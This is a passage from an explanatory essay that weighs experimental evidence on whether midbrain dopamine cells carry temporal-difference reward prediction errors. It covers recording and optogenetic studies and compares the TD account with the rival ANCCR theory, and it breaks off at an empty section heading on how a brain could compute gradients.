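
Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues began recording from single dopamine cells in monkeys in the 1980s. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's summary of the experiments, they implanted electrodes in a part of the brain with many dopamine cells and saw the cells fire when the monkeys received unexpected fruit juice. The researchers then taught the monkeys that a tone or a light came before the juice.

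Once a monkey had learned that the light predicted juice, its dopamine cells fired in a burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired less than usual around the time it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the cells were signalling the kind of reward prediction error that TD learning uses. The earlier juice example has the same pattern, including the negative error when the juice doesn't arrive.

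According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 percent of the cells in these experiments behaved this way. *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (Schultz, 2016) extends the claim to most midbrain dopamine cells in humans, monkeys and rodents.

The dip is especially informative because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so the cells can only be responding to the absence of something the animal expected then. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* adds that a reward excites the cells if it comes earlier than expected. If it comes late, they dip at the expected time and fire when the reward arrives.

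Simpler theories, such as the Rescorla–Wagner model, can also explain a dopamine burst at an unexpected reward. TD learning makes the more unusual prediction that errors occur whenever an animal's expectations change, even without a reward. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a test in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps, with reward becoming more likely towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence. The dopamine responses closely followed the difference between this sum and what the monkeys had predicted from earlier steps.

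The evidence is patchier that the error moves back through the delay from the juice to the cue, as it does in the juice example. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports small signals moving backwards like this in some tasks. Their absence in other tasks doesn't refute TD learning, because a learner that keeps traces of earlier states can correct its predictions for several of them at once.

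Recordings can't show that animals learn from the signal, no matter how closely they match the theory, because the cells might fire as a result of learning that happens elsewhere. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* makes the same point about the early recordings.

### Adding an error at the reward

To test whether the signal causes learning, researchers need to change it without changing the reward, which **optogenetics** lets them do. They make chosen cells produce a light-sensitive protein, usually by injecting a virus, and then activate or silence those cells by shining light through an optical fibre in the brain.

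Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method to undo blocking. The rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sucrose by going to a port. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound and the rats got the same sucrose. The sound already predicted the sucrose, so the rats should have learned little about the light.

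Some of the rats received one second of dopamine stimulation whenever the sucrose arrived, to imitate a positive error. One control group received the stimulation between trials, when it couldn't teach them about the light. Another received laser light with the sucrose, but their dopamine cells lacked the protein needed to respond to the laser.

When Steinberg and colleagues later presented the flashing light alone, the rats that had received stimulation with the sucrose spent more time at the port on the first test trial than either control group. Over all three test trials, however, the overall difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

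The researchers also tried to cancel a negative error. They taught rats to expect sucrose after a sound, then replaced the sucrose with water or, in a later experiment, with nothing. Rats normally stop going to the port after such a change. Those that received dopamine stimulation when they expected sucrose kept going more than the controls did, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. They still went less than before the sucrose was removed. The stimulation may have been too weak to cancel the whole dip in dopamine, or other circuits may also suppress behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

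The stimulation doesn't seem to have made the sucrose more enjoyable. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sucrose that they liked equally and stimulated dopamine cells while the rats drank one of them, but the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour. The rats in the main experiments hadn't merely grown fond of the port either, because they didn't spend extra time there before the cue came on.

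*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a related experiment in which monkeys saw one picture before juice and another before juice with added dopamine stimulation. The monkeys' dopamine cells came to respond more strongly to the picture that preceded the stimulation, and within 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys also preferred to choose it. An artificial error at the reward had therefore strengthened the cells' response to the cue, as TD learning predicts.

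These experiments show that extra dopamine activity at the time of a reward is enough to cause learning. They provide less evidence about whether animals normally learn this way, because light makes many cells fire together in a pattern that may never occur naturally. Steinberg's results fit the Rescorla–Wagner model as well as they fit TD learning, since the stimulation always came when the rats received or expected a reward.

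### Silencing the response to a cue

The two theories make different predictions about **second-order conditioning**. Suppose a light already predicts food, so V(light) = 1, and a new tone then comes before the light. Even if no food follows, TD learning produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light appears (with γ = 1), and the animal learns about the tone from this error.

Dopamine cells fire when a light like this appears, but it is hard to tell from recordings whether the burst is an error. If the light comes as a surprise, the error is V(light) − 0, which equals the value of the light. The burst could therefore represent how much reward the light predicts, while some other signal drives learning.

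In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors* (2020), Maes, Sharpe and colleagues separated these possibilities by silencing dopamine cells at the start of a cue. They first taught 16 rats that a visual cue, A, predicted a reward. Later, they played one of two new sounds, C or D, before A and gave no reward. On trials with C, they silenced dopamine cells for 2.5 seconds, beginning half a second before A appeared. On trials with D, they silenced the cells for just as long between trials. In a later test, the rats responded less to C than to D.

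Both accounts of the burst predict this result. If the burst is an error, silencing it removes the signal from which the rats would have learned about C. If the burst is the prediction itself, silencing it sets V(A) to 0, which also leaves no error to learn from.

The same rats had taken part in a blocking experiment, for which the two accounts give different predictions. Maes and colleagues presented A together with a new sound, X, followed by the usual reward, and again silenced dopamine cells at the start of A. The error at the reward is 1 − V(A). If the silencing removes only the error at the start of A, V(A) is still 1, so the error at the reward is 0 and the rats should learn nothing about X. If it removes the prediction, the error at the reward is 1 − 0 = 1, and they should learn about X.

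The rats learned no more about X than about Y, a sound that accompanied A without silencing at the start of the cue. They did learn about Z, a sound that accompanied a cue with no history of reward. The burst at A therefore seems to act as an error rather than as the prediction that makes the later reward unsurprising.

Finding no difference between X and Y could mean that the silencing didn't work, but silencing did reduce second-order learning in the same animals. The second-order result is not especially strong, since the reported z-score of 1.9 gives p = 0.03 only with a one-sided test. But a separate group of rats showed the same effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Silencing might also have acted as a negative error that taught the rats to avoid C. Maes and colleagues consider this unlikely because similar periods of silencing did not have that effect in earlier experiments.

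*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* describes experiments that changed dopamine activity in mice making visual choices. The paper concludes that the mice learned from the dopamine signal after the outcome, but not from the earlier signal at the visual stimulus, which it interprets as predicted value. The two studies are compatible because, under TD learning, an error at the stimulus should mainly affect what an animal learns about whatever came before it. It needn't change which choice the mouse makes once the stimulus is there.

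None of these tests establishes what an animal learns from the error. In textbook TD learning, the error changes the value of a cue. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine cells while rats were learning which events followed which. They concluded that the cues became associated with the later events but did not gain value themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the monkeys that came to prefer a picture after dopamine stimulation, although the tasks were very different. If Sharpe and colleagues are right, dopamine may help an animal learn how its world works as well as how much reward to expect. Maes and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with either kind of learning.

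### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

The standard theory treats the dopamine error as one number that all the cells share. Some AI systems instead use **distributional reinforcement learning**, in which many predictors together learn how likely each possible reward is. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine cells do something similar. The team, mostly from DeepMind, reanalysed recordings from mice in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard.

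The method needs only a small change to TD learning. Each predictor gives its own weights to positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue brings 0 or 10 drops of water equally often. A predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5, the average. If a predictor gives positive errors three times the weight, its prediction V settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5. One that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5. If 5 drops arrive, the optimistic predictor has an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +2.5.

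If dopamine cells work this way, the same reward should excite some of them and suppress others. In one task, mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of water. When they got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine cells fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. In the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 fired above their usual rate and 5 below, so differences between mice can't fully explain the result.

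In another task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. Ten of 31 cells responded significantly more strongly to the 50 percent odour than the standard theory predicts, and 9 responded significantly less strongly. Chance alone would have produced about 3 such cells in total.

Each cell's leaning was fairly consistent from one half of the data to the other, which suggests that the differences between cells were not just noise. The theory also correctly predicted that cells with relatively strong responses to positive errors would need larger rewards before their response turned positive. Dabney and colleagues reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards, including its separate peaks, from the cells' responses.

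This is impressive support for a detailed prediction from AI, but it is still based on recordings. The analysis of reward sizes also leaves out the first 200 milliseconds after each reward, when the cells responded positively to every amount. Dabney and colleagues suggest a more direct test, activating only the optimistic or only the pessimistic cells to see if the animal's expectations change to match. Even if the theory is right, all the cells predict the same thing, the amount of reward. Their differences don't give each striatal cell information about its own effect on the outcome. A deep network would need that information to follow its gradient.

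Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for the predictions themselves in the striatum. Most striatal cells are one of two types, D1 or D2, which have different dopamine receptors. The researchers changed the average reward and its variability separately. For example, a cue that always brings four drops and one that brings either two or six have the same average but different variability. Striatal activity reflected both the average and the variability. D1 cells mostly represented the upper end of the range of rewards, and D2 cells the lower end.

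Destroying the dopamine inputs to the striatum disorganized this code but left the coding of average reward intact. This result fits the idea that dopamine helps the striatum represent a distribution. But if dopamine's main role were to teach the striatum average values, the damage should have impaired the coding of those values too. The striatum may be able to learn them from another source.

### A circuit that computes the difference

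To produce a TD error, a brain has to compare its current value estimate with the one from a moment earlier. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), from Uchida's laboratory, proposes that a circuit between the D1 cells of the striatum and the dopamine cells of the midbrain makes this comparison. When Mesa reported on the study in June 2026, in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the team had released it as a preprint and presented it at a conference, but no journal had published it.

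A natural reward triggers learning in many parts of the brain at once, so the researchers replaced it with dopamine stimulation. Mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. After one odour, light activated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, on three quarters of trials. Nothing followed the other odour. The researchers adjusted the light for each mouse to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would.

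Over many days, five mice developed the familiar pattern. Dopamine rose at the odour, dipped when the expected stimulation didn't come, and rose less when the odour had predicted the stimulation. An earlier study had not found this. Three control mice, whose dopamine fibres didn't respond to light, didn't develop the pattern.

The response to the odour and the dip were each only about 5 percent as large as the response to uncued water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small because they stimulated a limited area on one side of the brain, or because a natural reward provides something that their stimulation lacked. The result shows that dopamine stimulation can start this kind of learning by itself, but it does not show how much of a normal dopamine response arises in the same way.

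The D1 cells in the stimulated area gradually became more active after the odour that predicted stimulation and stayed more active for the rest of the trial. They didn't respond to the dopamine itself. This is how a value estimate should behave. D2 cells did not show this increase.

Campbell and colleagues then turned to untrained mice and drove the D1 cells directly. If D1 activity represents value, the researchers were in effect choosing V and could calculate what the TD error should be. With no reward, and with time running continuously instead of in steps, the error is

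δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

The first term is how fast the value is changing. The second is negative whenever γ is less than 1. For instance, with γ = 0.53 per second, ln γ is about −0.63. If the value jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and later drops back to 0, the error should be a burst, then a steady −0.63, then a sharp dip. The error is negative while the value is flat because a discounted value should rise as a reward gets closer, and a flat value means the reward isn't getting closer.

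The researchers used seven patterns of stimulation. Two were trains of pulses lasting one and two seconds, three were three-second trains at different rates, and the other two ramped up or down. Dopamine changed much as the equation predicts:

| Stimulation of D1 cells | Dopamine response |
|---|---|
| Steady train of pulses | A burst at the start and a dip at the end, both larger for faster trains |
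| Later part of a long train | A level below normal, and lower for faster trains |
| Upward ramp | A small rise during the ramp and a large dip when it ends |
| Downward ramp | A large burst at the start, then a long period below normal |

The response to the upward ramp is relevant to the separate puzzle of why dopamine sometimes rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects.

Campbell and colleagues fitted a mathematical filter to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The filter adds the most recent D1 activity and subtracts the activity just before it. It accounted for 81 percent of the variation in dopamine release and 69 percent of the variation in the firing of dopamine cells. A model without the subtraction did worse, more complicated models did no better, and fixing γ at 1 made the predictions substantially worse. A larger group of 13 mice gave similar results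 with four of the patterns. In six control mice, whose D1 cells didn't respond to light, dopamine didn't change.

The direction of the first response surprised Campbell and colleagues. Activating D1 cells made dopamine cells fire within about 50 to 100 milliseconds, even though D1 cells inhibit the cells they contact and some contact dopamine cells directly. The most likely explanation is that D1 cells also suppress other cells that normally inhibit dopamine cells, but the researchers haven't identified the exact route.

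The balance between the early excitation and the later inhibition also gives an estimated discount factor of 0.53 per second. This is very close to one published estimate, 0.56, from mice that waited for rewards after a cue, but another published estimate is about 0.9. At 0.53 per second, a reward five seconds away is worth about 4 percent of an immediate one, while at 0.9 it is worth 59 percent. Because the published values differ so much, matching one of them is only weak support.

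Such steep discounting also limits the delays over which the circuit could learn on its own. Over the thirty seconds that Byrnes spends fetching his sweater, a factor of 0.9 per second would leave about 4 percent of the value, and 0.53 would leave practically nothing. People do learn over much longer delays, so the brain must also have other ways to connect events that are far apart in time. It might, for example, divide time into longer steps or use cells that discount more slowly. Campbell and colleagues found a similar subtraction in two other parts of the striatum, where the estimated factors were closer to 1, but the differences from the accumbens were not statistically significant.

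These results relied on artificial stimulation, so they also ran an experiment with water as the reward. They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then injected the accumbens with muscimol, a drug that suppresses activity there. The dopamine cells responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed it, but their response to unexpected water didn't increase. The cells responded as if the mice expected the water less, which suggests that the accumbens normally supplies part of the expectation. Muscimol silences D2 cells as well as D1 cells, so this experiment can't show that the D1 circuit alone was responsible.

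Outside scientists praised the study but told Mesa it had several limits. Kauê Costa, who co-wrote the history of dopamine research with Dudhabhate, said it wasn't clear how well the findings would apply to mice behaving naturally. The stimulated mice had shown their learning through small facial movements, and he would find the case stronger if stimulation changed their choices. He also pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist who called the study beautiful, said researchers still don't know how the brain decides what a reward is worth, where the error signals go, or how different areas use them.

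Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival ANCCR theory, accepts that the study identifies a circuit for the temporal-difference calculation but says it doesn't completely rule out his theory. ANCCR also requires the brain to calculate a difference between the current state and the previous one, so a circuit that does this could be part of either kind of learning.

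## Findings that challenge the temporal-difference account

In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri explains his alternative to temporal-difference (TD) learning. He argues that animals can learn to predict rewards by looking back for their causes, and that they need to look back only after something important has happened. A TD learner instead makes a prediction at every moment and corrects it at the next. Namboodiri gives the example of someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant. That person will probably think back over the day, blame the restaurant and avoid it afterwards.

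### How the backward-looking algorithm works

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). When a reward arrives, the algorithm checks which cues came shortly before it. If a bell rings ten times in an hour and juice arrives five times, always just after a bell, then the probability that a bell preceded a given juice delivery, p(bell | juice), is 1.

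The algorithm then subtracts the rate expected by chance. A lamp that is on for 90 percent of the hour precedes about 90 percent of the juice deliveries, so its score is about 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The bell rings only occasionally, so little is subtracted from its score.

To act on what it has learned, the animal also needs to know how likely juice is after a bell. Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other, using the fact that juice arrives half as often as the bell rings:

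p(juice | bell) = p(bell | juice) × p(juice) / p(bell) = 1 × 5/10 = 0.5

ANCCR combines the backward and forward associations into one number and adjusts it for other cues that could explain the reward. According to the theory, dopamine carries this adjusted number, which is high when an event matters enough for the animal to look for its cause. Juice matters from the start, and the bell comes to matter as the animal learns that it leads to juice. Dopamine cells therefore come to respond to the bell, as they would if they carried a TD error. Simulations of ANCCR also reproduce blocking and the effects of a reward's size and probability. Jeong and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had mostly tested situations in which the two theories make the same predictions.

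### Sugar at random times

They then measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average.

If dopamine carries a TD error, the first drops should produce the largest responses because the mice don't expect them, and the responses should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In ANCCR, the response depends on how far the average rate of sugar, calculated when a drop arrives and counting that drop, exceeds the baseline rate. Both rates start near zero in an animal that has never had sugar there, so the response should start small and grow.

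Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, and the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience in every mouse. This growth is hard to explain with TD learning, because a reward that the animal doesn't expect at all should already produce the largest possible error. The mice might have come to value sugar more, but Jeong and colleagues reject this explanation because the mice licked rapidly from the first drop. That evidence is good but not conclusive, because a thirsty mouse could lick at full speed and still come to like the sugar more. Jeong and colleagues also ruled out stress and the start of licking as explanations.

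The second test used the same recordings. Jeong and colleagues expected a TD learner to have a larger prediction error when a drop of sugar came early, but dopamine responded more strongly to a drop after a longer wait. Their prediction, though, depends on how the learner represents the wait. If it stores one value for the whole waiting period, each second without sugar lowers that value a little, so a drop after a longer wait produces a slightly larger error.

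Some of the other results are harder to explain with temporal-difference (TD) learning. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a cue and sugar from 3 seconds to 9, the mice soon changed when they licked, but their dopamine response to the cue didn't change significantly. Under TD learning with a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the cue should have lost nearly half its value. In another test, two cues in a row came before the sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine activity from the second cue until the sugar arrived. A simulated TD model could not learn under these conditions, but every mouse learned and developed a dopamine response to the first cue.

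### Whether TD models can fit anything

To calculate a TD error, researchers must first decide which states the animal distinguishes. It might treat every second since the last cue as a separate state, or the whole wait as one. Jeong and colleagues argue that researchers have unlimited freedom in this choice, and that this makes the theory "currently unfalsifiable". Namboodiri adds that the field could stagnate if researchers credit the whole family of TD models when one version succeeds but don't count the failures of individual versions against it. He also says in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* that the original model would require an animal to track the time since every cue that might later matter, which he considers impossible.

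Uchida replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that Jeong and colleagues had tested only fairly simple versions of TD learning. He also questioned how distinctive it is to look backwards, since a TD error at the time of a reward changes the value of the states that came before it. On memory, he pointed out that TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon very well on the computers of the early 1990s.

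He thinks ANCCR has trouble with some well-known results. If one cue predicts a reward with 90 percent probability and another with 10 percent, dopamine falls further when the more likely reward fails to arrive. A prediction error explains this directly, whereas ANCCR needs extra assumptions that nobody has tested. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud research centre in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests as Namboodiri's group and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though he had not yet published the work. Paton thinks Jeong and colleagues may have refuted one TD model but are far from refuting all of them.

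### Extra rewards with and without a warning

Uchida's laboratory also tested ANCCR in an experiment. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice on an odour, A, that was followed by water 75 percent of the time. Another odour, B, was never followed by water, and 40 percent of trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers later added water to three quarters of these blank trials. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a third odour, C, came before it.

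Both groups received the same amount of extra water, and water still followed odour A as often as before. The probability of water without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5 in both groups. If animals respond to a cue according to how much it raises the probability of a reward, both groups' responses to odour A should have weakened equally. But only the mice that received unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. The dopamine response to odour A also fell in the mice that smelled odour C before the extra water, but by much less.

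TD learning can explain the difference because the response to odour A depends on how much the odour changes the animal's expectations. Suppose water is worth 1 when it arrives and its value halves over the delay between odour and water. Odour A is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The value of the wait before a trial depends on what might come next. Suppose discounting over the rest of the wait reduces this value to 60 percent, and ignore rewards from later trials.

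| Extra water | Value just before odour A | Value at odour A | TD error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.285 |
| After odour C | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.195 |
| Without warning | 0.27 | 0.375 | 0.105 |

Unannounced water could arrive at any moment, so it raises the value of waiting more than water that comes only after another odour and another delay. Odour A is worth the same in all three cases, but it is less of an improvement on waiting when the water is unannounced.

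The explanation works only if the wait has a value, and Qian and colleagues tried several ways of representing the wait. A model that ignored it predicted no change in either group. One that timed it perfectly predicted roughly equal falls. A model with a single state for the whole experiment gave the right pattern, but only with steeper discounting than other studies had found. The best model assumed that a mouse is unsure how far through the wait it is. In this model, the mouse believes just after a trial that nothing will happen for a while, then gradually becomes more confident that the next trial is about to start. This also fits how the mice licked when water came without warning. They stopped after odour B, which signalled that no water was coming soon, and gradually started again.

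Namboodiri could fairly object that Qian and colleagues tried several TD models and kept the one that fitted. They answer this with a second set of simulations, in which they did not choose the states. They used TD errors to train small neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone, and the networks developed internal activity much like the uncertain beliefs in the best model. However, they trained the networks with backpropagation, in a way they call biologically implausible, so the simulations don't explain how a brain would learn such states.

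ANCCR did worse. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none produced the right pattern. In both groups, odour A came before half of the rewards, so the backward association that ANCCR calculates first was nearly the same, and no choice of settings could separate the groups. A revised version of ANCCR might pass this test.

Later evidence also supports backward learning. In ordinary **extinction**, an experimenter keeps presenting a cue but stops giving the reward. ANCCR updates its backward associations only when a reward arrives, so the old association should survive. But if rewards continue after a different cue, each reward should trigger a search for earlier cues that does not find the first one, and the association should fade. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that animals relearned the original association more slowly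 after this second procedure, and that suppressing dopamine at the other rewards prevented the slowing. A model in which animals just infer that they are in a new situation could not explain the slower relearning.

### Learning in a tenth of the trials

Another challenge from Namboodiri's laboratory concerns the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone meant sugar water was coming. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart.

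| | 60 seconds between trials | 600 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice in both groups began to lick after roughly an hour and a half of training. Removing nine out of ten trials did not slow their learning, because they learned ten times as much from each remaining trial. Groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds fitted the same rule, and mice that received shocks instead of sugar showed a similar effect. The rule failed for mice with an hour between trials, which needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted 1.3.

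Textbook TD learning assumes that the learning rate α does not depend on the time between trials. In the earlier juice example, five trials raise the cue's value to about 0.81, whether they are a minute or a day apart. A learner like this should learn much more in an hour with 50 trials than in an hour with six. TD models that assign a value to the wait can explain some benefit from spacing, because the cue is a bigger improvement after a long wait with no reward. But the version that Burke and colleagues simulated still needed more total time to learn when the trials were further apart.

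The researchers tested several other reasons why long waits might have helped. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50. Staying in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't significantly help the mice that had six trials. Extra tones during the long waits didn't impair learning, and two servings of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly, from about 9 trials to 12.

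The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When the tones still came a minute apart but sugar followed only half of them, the mice that learned needed 45 rewards instead of about 90. When sugar followed one tone in ten, dopamine began to respond to the tone after a median of five rewards, close to the number for mice that waited 600 seconds between trials.

ANCCR predicts this rule. It updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but continuously tracks how often cues and rewards occur. It combines the two using Bayes' rule, which gives sensible answers only if both cover the same period of past experience. With rewards a minute apart, the backward association gets 60 updates an hour, while with rewards ten minutes apart it gets six. For old experience to fade at the same pace in both cases, each of the six updates has to be ten times as large.

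Burke and colleagues also gave a TD model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards. The model fitted the licking fairly well, though less well than ANCCR, but didn't reproduce the eventual size of the dopamine responses. They call the change ad hoc because TD learning updates its values at every moment, which gives no reason for the learning rate to depend on the interval between rewards. Their objection is reasonable, but the result counts against a fixed learning rate more than against TD errors. A brain could calculate TD errors while a separate process sets how much it learns from them.

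Mice might also replay each trial in memory during the long waits, much as DQN trains repeatedly on stored experience. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because the extra tones should then have competed for replay and slowed learning. They accept that replay could explain the result if mice replayed rewarded experiences more often, but such replay would be close to the backward learning they propose.

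Another finding in the same study challenges TD errors more directly. In the juice example, V(delay) starts to rise before V(cue), so a missing reward should cause a dip at least as early in training as the cue causes a burst. When half of the tones brought sugar, dopamine in the six mice that learned and had dopamine recordings began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip began only after about 107. This delay is hard to explain by dips being smaller than bursts and so harder to detect, because the response to the tone was almost complete before the dip reached half its final size. A TD model could explain the order if animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when, but that would be difficult to reconcile with an error that moves back gradually from the reward to the cue.

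### Dopamine that rises before an expected reward

In 2013, researchers reported that dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. These **ramps** looked more like value than TD error, because value should rise as a reward gets closer, while the error in a well-trained animal should stay close to zero throughout the approach.

In 2020, Uchida's laboratory tested whether dopamine carries value or the change in value by training mice to approach a reward in virtual reality and then suddenly teleporting them. A jump towards the reward should raise dopamine to a lasting new level if it carries value, but only briefly if it carries the change in value. Uchida reports in The Transmitter that forward jumps caused brief rises and backward jumps caused brief falls, as expected of a TD error. When his group simulated the experiment with ANCCR, the signals did not show this pattern.

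A TD error can ramp if an animal's value estimate climbs more steeply near the reward than discounting requires, which fits the small rise in dopamine during the artificial ramps in the circuit study. But it is unclear why the estimate would stay so steep, because a positive error late in the approach should raise the values just before it, shrinking the error on later trials until the ramp disappears. Namboodiri argues in The Transmitter that a permanent ramp therefore contradicts the original TD model. One group of modified models attributes the ramp to the animal's uncertainty about where it is and includes a correction that sustains it. He objects that the signal in these models is still called a "prediction error" even though the models work quite differently from the original.

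Ramps could also come from two learning systems. One slowly stores a value for each place, as ordinary TD learning does. The other uses a mental map to work out how far away the reward is. Suppose the map helps set the target but the prediction comes only from stored values:

error = reward + discounted blend of mapped and stored value for the new place − stored value of the old place

Early in training, the stored values are close to zero while the mapped values already rise towards the goal, so the error also rises. This rise should fade as the stored values approach the mapped ones. In 2020, Guru and colleagues found that ramps faded very slowly in mice running between rewards at the two ends of a track, and returned when the rewards changed. In 2023, Krausz and colleagues found that a reward at one location made the next ramp towards it larger even when the animal took a different route.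 Simple TD learning wouldn't produce that change, because it updates only the values of places an animal has just visited. Simulations of the two-system model reproduce both results, but the model doesn't specify how the brain would calculate the mapped values or how much weight it would give them.

In ANCCR's explanation, ramps appear when a series of cues shows the reward getting closer and the animal's memory for past events is short compared with the trial. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea and concluded in its favour. Ramps alone therefore don't settle the dispute. The teleport results are stronger evidence for TD errors because they depend on a sudden change in value.

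### Dopamine signals about other things

The experiments so far mostly concern how dopamine relates to reward, but dopamine cells also respond to many other things. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and others reported in 2019 that, as mice navigated a virtual maze, some individual cells responded to what the mice saw and others to movement or to mental demands of the task. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected a simple prediction-error model to explain the data, and that it didn't.

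He and his colleagues have since proposed that each dopamine cell calculates an error from only some of the available information. Suppose a mouse's estimate of 0.7 comes partly from what it sees (0.5) and partly from its position (0.2). One cell might track changes in the first part, and another might track changes in the second. Their errors would look very different but would add up to the usual TD error. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, objects that this model matches only the general pattern of the data, not the actual numbers.

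Dudman and Luke Coddington favour **policy learning**, in which an animal adjusts its behaviour directly, somewhat as policy-gradient methods do. They studied mice that were learning a task from scratch, whereas many earlier experiments used animals that had almost mastered one. In 2023 they proposed that dopamine sets the rate of learning and does not carry the error. Dudman compares learning to steering a boat, where large corrections help at first but later make the driver overshoot. Their proposal could explain why dopamine cells still respond, though more weakly, to rewards that an animal fully expects.

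The two theories are hard to separate in experiments that add dopamine. A learning rule multiplies the learning rate by the error, so raising either can make an animal learn more. Paton thinks both kinds of learning may occur, in different parts of the brain.

Other studies found dopamine responses to cues unrelated to reward. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) reported that new, neutral cues caused dopamine release in mice, which faded as the cues became familiar. Dopamine might therefore signal novelty, but *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty can't be the whole explanation.

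Researchers presented 14 rats with pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D, without any food. Dopamine rose at the start of every cue, and all the responses shrank with repetition, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue. In a second group of five rats, the researchers then reversed the pairs. The responses to B and D returned at once, although the rats had already met those cues many times. Responses also returned when they swapped the cues so that B followed C and D followed A.

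No cue in this phase had any value, so a TD error about reward should have been zero throughout. The results fit a prediction error about what the rats would see or hear next. Silencing experiments suggest that animals learn from such signals. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) gave animals a reward followed by a cue. The animals normally learned how the cue related to the reward, but not when the researchers silenced dopamine cells at the transition from reward to cue. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

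Some dopamine cells seem to specialize. Cells that connect to the tail of the striatum respond to threats but not rewards, and The Transmitter reports that researchers have found prediction errors about actions in the same region. In young songbirds, dopamine signals errors in their own singing. When a male bird is courting, his dopamine cells stop responding to water or to his song and respond instead to the female's call.

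Dopamine levels also fluctuate when a mouse sits still with no task. Nicolas Tritsch of McGill University, who led a 2023 study of this activity, found that the background fluctuations overshadowed the response to a reward. He thinks it would be hard for a cell in the striatum to learn about rewards from changes in dopamine alone.

### How much of Sourbut's claim survives

Sourbut's "definitely" is justified if he meant only that some dopamine signals reflect changes in predicted reward and that animals can learn from them. Every version of TD learning compares one value estimate with the next. The teleport experiment, the circuit study and the second-order conditioning experiments all support the idea that the brain makes this comparison, and none of the results from Namboodiri's laboratory rules it out.

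It is too strong to say that animals definitely learn about reward by the textbook method. That method has one error signal and a learning rate that ignores the time between rewards, and it struggles to explain the results from Burke's mice even though they had only one tone to learn about. Namboodiri knows of no single TD model that explains all the findings that researchers attribute to prediction errors. But ANCCR can't explain them all either, and it failed Qian's test because of how its first step works. Mark Humphries, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham who isn't on either side, told The Transmitter that the story had seemed complete but isn't.

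## How a brain could compute gradients

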